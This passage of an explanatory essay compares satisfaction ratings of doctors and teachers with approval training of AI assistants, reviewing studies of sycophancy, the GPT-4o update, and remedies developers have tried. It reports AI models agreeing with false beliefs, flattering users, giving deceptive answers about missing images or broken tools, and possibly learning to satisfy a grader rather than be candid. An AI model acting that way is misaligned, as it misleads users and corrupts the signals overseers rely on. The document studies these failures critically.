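| Trust | 0.24 and 0.25 | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.01 and 0.02 |
| Intention to use it | 0.29 and 0.32 | −0.18 and −0.23 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Quality of its information | 0.26 and 0.26 | −0.27 and −0.33 | −0.08 and 0.00 |

Readers liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and didn't seem to care about uncritical agreement. That last result seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred to be agreed with, probably because these readers were judging someone else's conversation. The man with the cough may be pleased to hear that he is right to want an antibiotic, but a stranger reading the exchange has no reason to be. The results are also correlations between opinions, so they can't show that excitement causes trust.

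### How training enlarges a small preference

The idea that approval training causes sycophancy comes mainly from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in five assistants and then looked at existing data in which people had compared answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. This made the explanation plausible but did not show how strong the preference was or whether training on it would make an assistant worse.

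*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference again in three public datasets. The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains assistants and so has an interest in the result. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user) and judged whether the user's claim was sound. The grader matched human labels about 92 to 93 percent of the time on two test sets.

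| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of comparisons in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was deserved, because the user was often right. When users made an invalid claim about morals or a personal conflict, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these figures may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so their exact sizes are unreliable.

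Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what training does with such a preference. Their analysis starts from the usual way of building a reward model, which assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

difference in reward = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If 60 percent prefer the agreeable answer to the one that corrects the user, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its reward:

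probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × reward)

β stands for how hard the developer trains toward high rewards. Suppose that an assistant starts out agreeing with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time, and that all agreeable answers earn one reward and all corrections another.

| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Agreement after training, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
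|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 77% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 22% | 16% | 5% |

In this model, training turns raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit of agreeing. If raters slightly preferred to be corrected, the same procedure would nearly eliminate sycophancy. An assistant that is already sure of the facts is safer, because it almost never agrees with the false belief and training has little agreement to amplify.

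Raters' dislike of fawning, which Rehani and colleagues found, would give only limited protection against a rise in agreement. Suppose one in ten of the agreeable answers is so obsequious that 99 percent of raters reject it, while 60 percent prefer each of the other nine to a correction. With β = 1, agreement would still rise from 30 to about 37 percent, because training would nearly eliminate the obsequious answers but make the mild ones more common.

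Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply with "Are you sure?" For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. Public reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeable answers had the higher average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They tested open reward models, and companies' proprietary ones may favor different answers.

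Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that raters are more biased when they wrote the question themselves, since they may share the mistake in it. For mistaken moral claims, the bias was by far the largest among Chatbot Arena's users, who were voting on answers to their own questions, which fits this conjecture. Overall, though, paid workers leaned toward agreeable answers just as often as Arena users did, which doesn't fit it. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up clicks are a particularly risky approval signal, because they always come from the person who asked.

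### Is approval training the main cause?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is in place before approval training starts. Developers usually teach an assistant to predict text (pre-training), then have it imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on approval (preference training). Few companies publish the versions from each stage, but the makers of three small families of open models do. Yang and colleagues ran every version through three tests of sycophancy, and the table shows the results averaged across the three families.

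| Share of sycophantic answers | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or validating users who want advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The average change across all nine was close to zero. The largest single rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from one model family's last training stage, which used problems with checkable answers and did not reward approval.

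The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the models that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The fine-tuning examples and the preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The preference data still leaned toward sycophancy, since preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in all three model families.

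This is a serious challenge to the usual explanation, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge a gap. Larger commercial models that had already gone through approval training wrote many of the example conversations. People's preference for agreeable answers may have shaped those models and then passed to the small ones through the conversations, and the study can't rule this out. It also covers only small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and doesn't test training on clicks from a product's users.

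Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy after approval training than before it, and they attribute the increase to the comparison data. Yang and colleagues would look first at the examples that developers choose for earlier training stages. The two sets of results are compatible, because if reward models favor agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, approval training can raise sycophancy on some questions and lower it on others while the average hardly changes. The two explanations still conflict on the remedy, since cleaning up the comparison data would achieve little if the model is already sycophantic before approval training.

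Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that human comparisons were a weak source of sycophancy, and they tested another possible source, the AI judges that developers now often use in place of human raters. These judges follow written instructions. The team had a model write such instructions for values like supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

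They then trained a small Llama model under each set of instructions, and under a paired set that favored the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately on 39.9 percent of test questions when the instructions favored the value and 36.9 percent when they favored its opposite. The first rate was higher for all 20 values. But the researchers had picked those values because they expected them to cause problems, and when they chose 20 values at random, the first rate was higher for some and lower for others. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to be sycophantic by describing kindness badly, even without using any user's approval, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

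### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in what became an unplanned test of approval training on a product in everyday use. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and endorsing reckless decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts over the following days. The update had combined several changes that each looked useful alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues summarize the cause as too much weight on short-term preferences.

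Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though it later promised to add one, so it had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the new version.

The users' trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it measured how much people liked the assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic answers higher and don't recognize them as less objective, so a more sycophantic model should do well in such a trial. The expert testers were more like colleagues who review a professor's exams, since they judged the assistant's behavior and not how it made them feel.

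The episode is the clearest sign that approval signals can affect a widely used assistant, but OpenAI is the only source for the cause. The company changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the clicks alone, so the clicks may have been the main reason or one of several. The episode also doesn't show that every use of approval has this effect, since OpenAI attributed the problem to adding one signal that weakened another.

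It is unclear how much harm this did. Yang and colleagues mention cases that led to lawsuits against OpenAI, in which people have linked sycophantic chatbots to reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. These alleged harms are far graver than someone not writing an apology, but a few cases can't show how often such harms occur or what a more candid assistant would have changed.

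### User profiles and newer models

An assistant can also become more sycophantic after training, when it has information about the user. Many assistants now store user profiles or past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim that an assistant shouldn't simply endorse, and sent them to 14 models. They varied only the context given to the model before each message.

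| What the model saw first | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about math, science and coding | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long conversation about math, science and coding, no profile | −1.5 |

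These results suggest that the assistant would be a little more likely to go along with the plan of the man with the cough to take last year's antibiotics if it knew that he distrusts doctors who hold back medicine. The profile raised the rate for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Real profiles are often sparser than the ones in the test, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

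The models also agreed inappropriately most often with the people least open to disagreement. Without any profile, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2 percent when the message signaled that the user didn't want to hear objections, and 14.0 percent when it signaled that they did. Users who don't want to hear objections may be the ones who most need a candid answer.

The differences between models are larger than any of these effects. With no profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, date from late 2025 and early 2026, and their makers have released others since. Still, the range shows that current training methods do not inevitably produce a high rate.

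A low rate does not prove that an assistant is candid, either. None of the messages contained a plainly true claim, and the score doesn't penalize a model for challenging a user who is right, so an assistant that argued with every user would do perfectly on this test.

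## Where the comparison with assistants holds and where it breaks down

The studies of doctors, teachers and freelancers didn't test AI assistants, so applying their findings to assistants is an argument by analogy. The conclusions here about the four steps in the critics' argument are therefore inferences, except where the evidence comes from an experiment with assistants.

### Link 1: preferring to be pleased

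The human evidence supports link 1 for assistants. Patients gave higher ratings after receiving an antibiotic that probably didn't help them, and physics students felt they had learned more from the lecture that taught them less. Neither group could easily check what they had received, and people who ask an assistant for advice often can't either.

Cheng and colleagues found this preference in assistants' users, but they compared flattering replies with disapproving ones. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. The 391 participants each discussed a personal problem with one of the two. They rated the sycophantic assistant 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for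 making them feel validated, but rated the two about equally for information and practical advice. So people like being supported, beyond any dislike of disapproval.

Other human evidence suggests that candor might lower satisfaction scores only slightly. Patients and parents were often content with a refusal that came with an explanation and a plan, and an assistant can provide both.

Comparing answers side by side may also make raters more receptive to candor. The man with the cough hears one doctor and never learns what another would have told him. People who compare two answers for training can see the agreeable one beside the candid one, and a good explanation of why antibiotics don't work on viruses could persuade them to prefer the candid one. This might be one reason raters lean only slightly toward agreement, though nobody in these studies tested it. Thumbs-up clicks don't have this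 advantage, because the user usually sees only one answer.

### Links 2 and 3: a bonus and a training signal

The human studies provide almost no evidence on link 2. Among doctors whose employers rewarded satisfaction, the reward made up 2 or 3 percent of pay. If a bonus of that size rises in proportion to a score based on thirty surveys, a patient who doesn't choose the top answer costs the doctor about 0.1 percent of her pay. She may well accept that loss to refuse an antibiotic. An assistant has no pay, and the closest equivalent to the size of the bonus is the weight that the developer gives approval signals relative to everything else in training. The GPT-4o update showed that a developer can get that weight wrong.

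The evidence for link 3 among professionals is weak, and much of it is self-reported. Doctors also have reasons not to change much in response to a survey, since the sums are small, the scores are too noisy to learn from, and doctors have other duties. Most of those reasons don't apply to training, so the weak evidence among professionals shouldn't reassure us about assistants. For assistants, the evidence for link 3 has to come from training experiments, and their results differ on how much approval training adds.

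Chance matters far less in training than in a doctor's score. In the sample that Bhattacharjee and colleagues drew from HH-RLHF, the paid workers' dataset, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of roughly 10,900 comparisons that weren't ties. The standard error at that size is about half a percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 9-point lean above an even split. With thirty comparisons, the standard error would be 9 points, as large as the lean itself. A doctor's patients could lean this way without thirty surveys revealing it, but a reward model trained on the full dataset will almost certainly learn the preference.

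A large sample reduces random error but leaves systematic bias in place. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. More ratings of the same kind would only strengthen that tendency.

Further training can also enlarge a bias, whereas a doctor's bonus may stay at 2 or 3 percent for years. One experiment with AI judges measured the gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained to favor a value, such as supportiveness, and models trained to favor its opposite. The gap was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the sizes aren't typical, but a systematic bias should produce this kind of steady growth.

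Chance still affects training, because reward models make random errors on individual answers and training favors high rewards, including mistaken ones. If a reward model scores 64 equally good answers with random errors, the top-scoring answer will typically be overrated by more than two standard deviations. These errors can lead to odd or useless answers, but they don't push answers toward flattery in particular.

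### What holds a professional back

A doctor who wants a better rating is still restrained by her conscience and by the knowledge that she could lose her license, patients could sue, and colleagues may see her prescriptions. Assistants are trained on signals besides ratings, such as problems with checkable answers, and many developers also write down how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec.

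These counterweights can be weaker than they look because they may depend on the same user feedback they are supposed to counteract. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first account of the episode, explains that the company teaches its models to apply the principles in its Model Spec partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. This is like a medical school teaching ethics partly by having patients grade students' answers. The written values can also cause problems themselves, as they did when the "social harmony" instructions called for an AI judge to reward answers that avoided correcting users.

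The company, not the assistant, faces lawsuits over the assistant's advice. These lawsuits can still be a counterweight to satisfaction scores, since the company decides how to train the next version, but they take years, whereas a patient's complaint can reach a hospital in a week.

Another difference is that a doctor who gives in to a patient usually knows it. In the survey that Zgierska and colleagues analyzed, about half of the doctors admitted to prescribing inappropriately because of ratings. A doctor who knows she is giving in can also refuse when a drug would be dangerous. An assistant can become sycophantic without anyone choosing it, because raters pick the answers they like and engineers try to make it helpful. A survey wouldn't reveal a choice that nobody made, so the developer has to test for the problem.

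The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because people can also drift toward pleasing others without deciding to. Instructors who went back to lecturing after students complained may have sincerely concluded that lectures work better. Developers also make choices about training data, and Yang and colleagues argue that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from those choices. In all three model families the paper studied, the four datasets with the strongest sycophantic pattern were example conversations that developers had selected or generated. Yang and colleagues add that developers benefit when sycophancy increases engagement, while the risks mostly fall on users.

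### Testing and withdrawing a model

Developers can test an assistant in ways that no hospital can test its doctors. Paterniti and colleagues had to arrange 298 visits by people playing patients to learn how doctors respond to one kind of request. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 language models, which produced 3,240 answers. Each message described a decision and the way the user was leaning. Sending identical messages avoided two problems with using actors, which are that the patients may differ from one doctor to the next and that a doctor may recognize an actor.

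A company can also randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and compare the results. With millions of users, chance differences between the groups are rarely a problem, whereas Fenton's second trial could randomize only 53 clinicians, too few to support many firm conclusions.

Developers can also undo a mistake quickly by restoring an earlier version of a model, but a hospital can't restore its doctors' earlier habits that way. OpenAI began rolling back its GPT-4o update after three days, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), while the Medicare pain questions counted toward hospitals' payments for about five years.

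These advantages make the case for approval training stronger than the case for paying doctors by their ratings, but they depend on measuring the right thing, as the failure of OpenAI's user trial showed. A randomized comparison of two assistants gives excellent evidence only about what it measures, so a developer that measures only approval will get a precise estimate of approval alone.

Assistants can also change quickly, for better or worse. A doctor who starts giving in to patients affects perhaps a few thousand people, and others in the same town can see someone stricter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so one update can, within days, change the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive.

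### Link 4: harm

The human evidence somewhat weakens the case for link 4. In the best-measured harm, students of well-rated teachers scored a fraction of a point lower in later courses. The association between patient satisfaction and death may reflect how ill the patients already were. None of this evidence suggests that pleasing clients generally does great damage.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is also reassuring. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone, talked for about three minutes with a chatbot set up to resemble ordinary products, or talked with one that had also been told to help them feel confident in their initial leaning.

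The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people leaning in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82 percent expected the gap to widen. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the participant's leaning in 77 percent of its considerations, the gap was about the same as without a chatbot.

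So a flattering adviser can still be better than none if it also says something useful. The critics should take this seriously, because patients with a slightly too agreeable doctor may also do better than people without one. But in the experiment, participants who talked with the more sycophantic chatbot ended up more certain of their choices than those who talked with the ordinary one, while their accuracy improved less. The difference in accuracy wasn't always statistically significant. Students who watched the fluent lecturer similarly gained confidence without gaining knowledge.

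Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, as one possible explanation for their result, that people may recognize an assistant's flattery and discount it, much as an employer discounts an excellent transcript when everyone is getting A's. Their data give this little support. If discounting explained the result, one would expect participants who named flattery as a major concern about AI to respond to the chatbot differently from everyone else, but they responded about the same way.

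Users who discount inflated praise also can't recover the information that the inflation destroyed. A man who knows that his assistant praises every business plan can't tell from that praise whether his own is good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions of ChatGPT, reports that some users no longer knew which of its answers to believe. The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was useful partly because 38 percent of the points it raised went against the user.

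The decisions in that experiment were mostly impersonal, and the researchers caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at personal problems. For three weeks, 1,364 people either talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used none. People with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had labeled the measure exploratory. If it is real, ratings of the assistant wouldn't measure it, just as a survey of drivers wouldn't measure the pollution from cars that should have failed inspection.

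The worst harms reported with AI assistants have no good equivalent in the studies of professionals. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell how many of these crises the assistant caused without knowing how many would have happened anyway. But a small average effect can hide severe harm to a few people, and neither the chatbot experiments nor the studies of grades were designed to find such rare harm.

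### Users who leave

Even if a developer stopped training on clicks and comparisons, users could still move to a more agreeable assistant, as patients move to doctors who prescribe more freely. Users can also switch more easily, since they only need to open another app, while a patient has to find a doctor who accepts her insurance and get an appointment.

This pressure could reach the assistant even without any approval signal in its training. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success. A company that releases only the updates that raise its return rate selects for whatever brings people back. Cheng and colleagues argued in their 2025 preprint that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement.

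Whether sycophancy does bring people back is less clear, because the two best experiments disagree.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| What people discussed | Their own personal situations | Set decisions, mostly about money |
| Sycophantic assistant compared with | A neutral one and a challenging one | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat sycophantic |
| Choice | Which of the three to keep talking to | The same chatbot again, or a different one |
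| Result | 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic one | People chose the more sycophantic one again 1.5 percentage points less often |

In the first experiment, people tried all three assistants without labels. If they had chosen at random, about a third would have picked each one. Those who picked the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. People seem to notice this difference, and a majority prefer the assistant they feel understands them.

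In the second, people also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). All these differences are tiny, and the difference in choices could be due to chance. The study is good evidence against a strong demand for extra flattery, at least when people are deciding how to divide a budget.

The results are compatible if people like some agreement but gain nothing from more. Ibrahim's neutral assistant offered none, while Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot may already have offered about as much as people want, as its designers suggest. Rehani and colleagues found no correlation (−0.01) between readers' intention to use a chatbot and its overall sycophancy, though the readers were judging other people's conversations. If people do want only some agreement, competition would keep assistants from becoming neutral but wouldn't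 make them ever more flattering. The amount people want may also depend on the topic, and those seeking comfort after a breakup could prefer more flattery than those choosing an investment.

All 54 released models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But since 2024 the trend toward more sycophancy has been small and statistically insignificant, and at that rate the models would need about ten years to match the more sycophantic chatbot. Participants also chose GPT-5.2 again about 5 or 6 percentage points more often than the older GPT-4o, a bigger difference than sycophancy made, so assistants can apparently win users by being better.

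The retirement of GPT-4o shows how people can react when a company takes away an assistant they find agreeable. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, Reddit filled with complaints, and one user said he was done with the company. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some users had lost a working routine and others a persona they had grown fond of. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, some of whom had said they preferred its style, then announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that a small group begged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to keep it. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* describes people in relationships with AI companions looking for somewhere to move them.

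This is evidence that some users will leave, or threaten to, and that a company will sometimes give in, but not that users leave in large numbers. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still picked GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates the model's appeal, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. People may also have liked GPT-4o more for its warmth or its writing than for agreeing with them. Data on users who switched companies, and on how sycophantic their old and new assistants were, would be more informative than complaints.

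Competition might even help users. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a theoretical paper, models several AI providers with different aims competing to advise one user. In this model, competition can serve the user well if some mixture of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own, which is roughly what the paper calls market alignment. That condition is doubtful here. If every provider mainly wants people to come back, no mixture of their aims amounts to wanting the man with the cough to leave last year's antibiotics alone. A provider that sells accuracy to hospitals or law firms would have a different aim, which could make the condition more plausible.

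### Findings without a counterpart

Some of the strongest objections to ratings of people don't carry over to AI assistants. Students rated a male instructor above a female one for identical online courses, and Ryerson's faculty won its case largely on evidence of this kind. Raters who compare two written answers from the same assistant have no instructor's gender to favor. An assistant with a name and a voice might face a similar bias, but we can't estimate its strength from the studies of teachers.

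Medicare's adjustments for patients' age, language and health are also mostly unnecessary when the same person compares two answers to the same question, because a generous rater is generous to both. Who the raters are still matters, because the reward model is trained on their preferences. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, paid workers playing the user favored agreeable answers much more than annotators in five countries did.

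Lecturers can raise their ratings by grading leniently. Assistants don't formally grade their users, but people do ask them what they think of an essay or a business idea, and generous praise is much like a lenient mark. For these requests, the evidence on grades is probably a better guide than the evidence on prescriptions.

Sympathy may affect ratings of assistants less than ratings of people. Employers on the freelance website spared freelancers, but most users have no reason to spare a program, so a thumbs-down should be easier to give and more honest than a low rating for a person. The people who begged OpenAI to keep GPT-4o may be an exception.

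## Which remedies carry over to assistants

Hospitals and universities have tried six ways of reducing the pressure to please clients, but almost nobody measured whether professionals became more candid afterwards. Developers can try a version of each remedy on assistants, and since 2025 some have published results.

| Remedy | Where institutions tried it | Measured effect | Counterpart for assistants |
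|---|---|---|---|
| Take the score out of high-stakes decisions | Ryerson, USC and Oregon; Medicare's pain questions | No results on candor | Less weight for approval in release decisions and training |
| Teach people to refuse or correct well | Two trials with American doctors | About as many unneeded tests and scans as before | Training that rewards good corrections |
| Ask what happened, not how pleased clients were | HCAHPS; Oregon's surveys | No clear sign that such questions track quality better | Reports of specific errors |
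| Adjust scores and require enough surveys | Medicare's hospital payments | Steadier hospital scores; no results on candor | Corrections for whatever inflates ratings |
| Add judgment by peers or experts | Ryerson, USC and Oregon | No results on candor | Expert testers and outside evaluators |
| Set shared limits | Wellesley's cap on average grades; Harvard's cap on A's from 2027 | Fewer Wellesley students strongly recommended their professors | A common ceiling on sycophancy |

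### Approval in release decisions and training

For an assistant, the closest equivalent of a tenure decision is the developer's decision to release it. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025 because users in a trial liked it, although some expert testers had doubts. On May 2, OpenAI listed what it would change:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trials with users looked good.
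- It would add sycophancy tests to its checks before release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing by its own experts.
- It might let some users volunteer to try a model and comment on it before launch.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said they are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryerson's committees similarly kept the student survey as a source of information after they stopped using it to judge teaching.

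Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI has kept these promises. It published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025, but its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block even internal use, but the overview doesn't mention sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without publishing the results.

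Publishing a bad result doesn't stop a release either. For its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI used a test designed by its competitor Anthropic, in which a user asks a question and adds misleading information. xAI released the new model even though, according to Gizmodo, it scored 0.19 or 0.23, depending on the version, compared with 0.07 for the previous model (lower is better).

Developers can also give approval less weight in training. Shapira and colleagues' model of training shows what to expect. Suppose again that an assistant starts out agreeing with a false belief 30 percent of the time and that 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeable answer, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.41. The developer can multiply this advantage by a weight w and subtract a penalty d for inappropriate agreement:

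odds of agreeing after training = (0.3 / 0.7) × e^(2 × (0.41w − d))

The 2 is the strength of training (β).

| Training signal | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| Approval at full weight (w = 1, d = 0) | 49% |
| Approval at half weight (w = 0.5, d = 0) | 39% |
| No approval (w = 0, d = 0) | 30% |
| Approval at full weight, with a penalty twice as large as its advantage (w = 1, d = 0.81) | 16% |

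Removing approval from training only prevents sycophancy from growing. Yang and colleagues found that their models were already sycophantic before approval training, so a developer who wants less of it has to change the earlier training data or add a penalty for sycophancy. But if the grader applying the penalty can't tell a mistaken user from one who is right, the assistant may learn to argue with both.

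### Training an assistant to correct people

OpenAI added a signal of this kind for GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69 percent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 percent less often to paying users.

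Neither trial that taught doctors to refuse unneeded tests had an effect like this. The difference makes sense, because a doctor can ignore her training, while an assistant's training directly changes its answers. But OpenAI both trained the assistant and measured the result. It also reported only the relative drop in real use, which could mean a fall from 10 sycophantic answers in 100 to 3, or from 1 to 0.3.

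The model may also have learned to satisfy the grader, much as some calculus teachers at the Air Force Academy may have prepared students for the exam at the expense of their performance in later courses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on LessWrong, raises the concern that training against flattery will eventually teach models to flatter in ways that users don't notice. It still describes the move away from blatant flattery as a large improvement in the short term.

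OpenAI's work on a related problem gives some support to this worry. The company gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Compared with the older o3 model, deceptive answers fell from 87 to 9 percent when the user asked about a missing image, and from 61 to 11 percent when a browsing tool was broken. But on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from outside researchers that a model should decline to answer, the share of questions the model recognized as such rose only from 44 to 53 percent. The smaller gain may mean that the model mostly learned to admit failure on the kinds of task it had practiced, and learned less about admitting ignorance in general.

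Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, started from real requests for personal guidance. To find them, it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000, and ran a classifier. It then checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic reports sycophancy in 9 percent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

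Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* describes Anthropic's remedy for sycophancy. Anthropic looked for what triggered it, such as users criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. The company then wrote artificial relationship scenarios and had Claude answer each one twice. Another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's description of ideal behavior, so the grades did not depend on user approval.

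Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. This suggests that it learned more than how to handle the practice scenarios, though other differences between the two models may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic also tested new models on conversations in which Claude had previously been sycophantic. If it chose those conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, some of the improvement may be due to chance, since Opus 4.6 would probably do better on a second try.

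### Asking users what went wrong

A user who reports a factual error tells the developer more than one who clicks thumbs-down, just as a patient who says that nobody explained a test tells a hospital more than one who only reports being dissatisfied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. A grading model with web access checks the new model's answers, so an annoyed user's report can get a conversation into the test without lowering the score.

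GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers were only 3 percent less likely to contain an error, because each answer made more claims. For example, if 10 percent of claims are wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 65 percent chance of containing an error. If 7.7 percent are wrong but the answer has 12 claims, the chance is still 62 percent. A developer could truthfully advertise either the 23 percent or the 3 percent improvement.

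Users can only flag errors they notice. If an assistant agrees with the man with the cough that he needs an antibiotic, he won't report the error. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI therefore also used difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and it reports large improvements on them. Ratings collected after outcomes are known might catch more of these errors. The closest thing to such ratings is OpenAI's promise in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

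### Correcting ratings for what inflates them

Medicare adjusts hospitals' scores for the patients they treat, and OpenAI now adjusts some health scores for the length of the answers. Its HealthBench test grades answers against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. To estimate how much length adds, OpenAI ran several models at different settings for wordiness. The adjustment is

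adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
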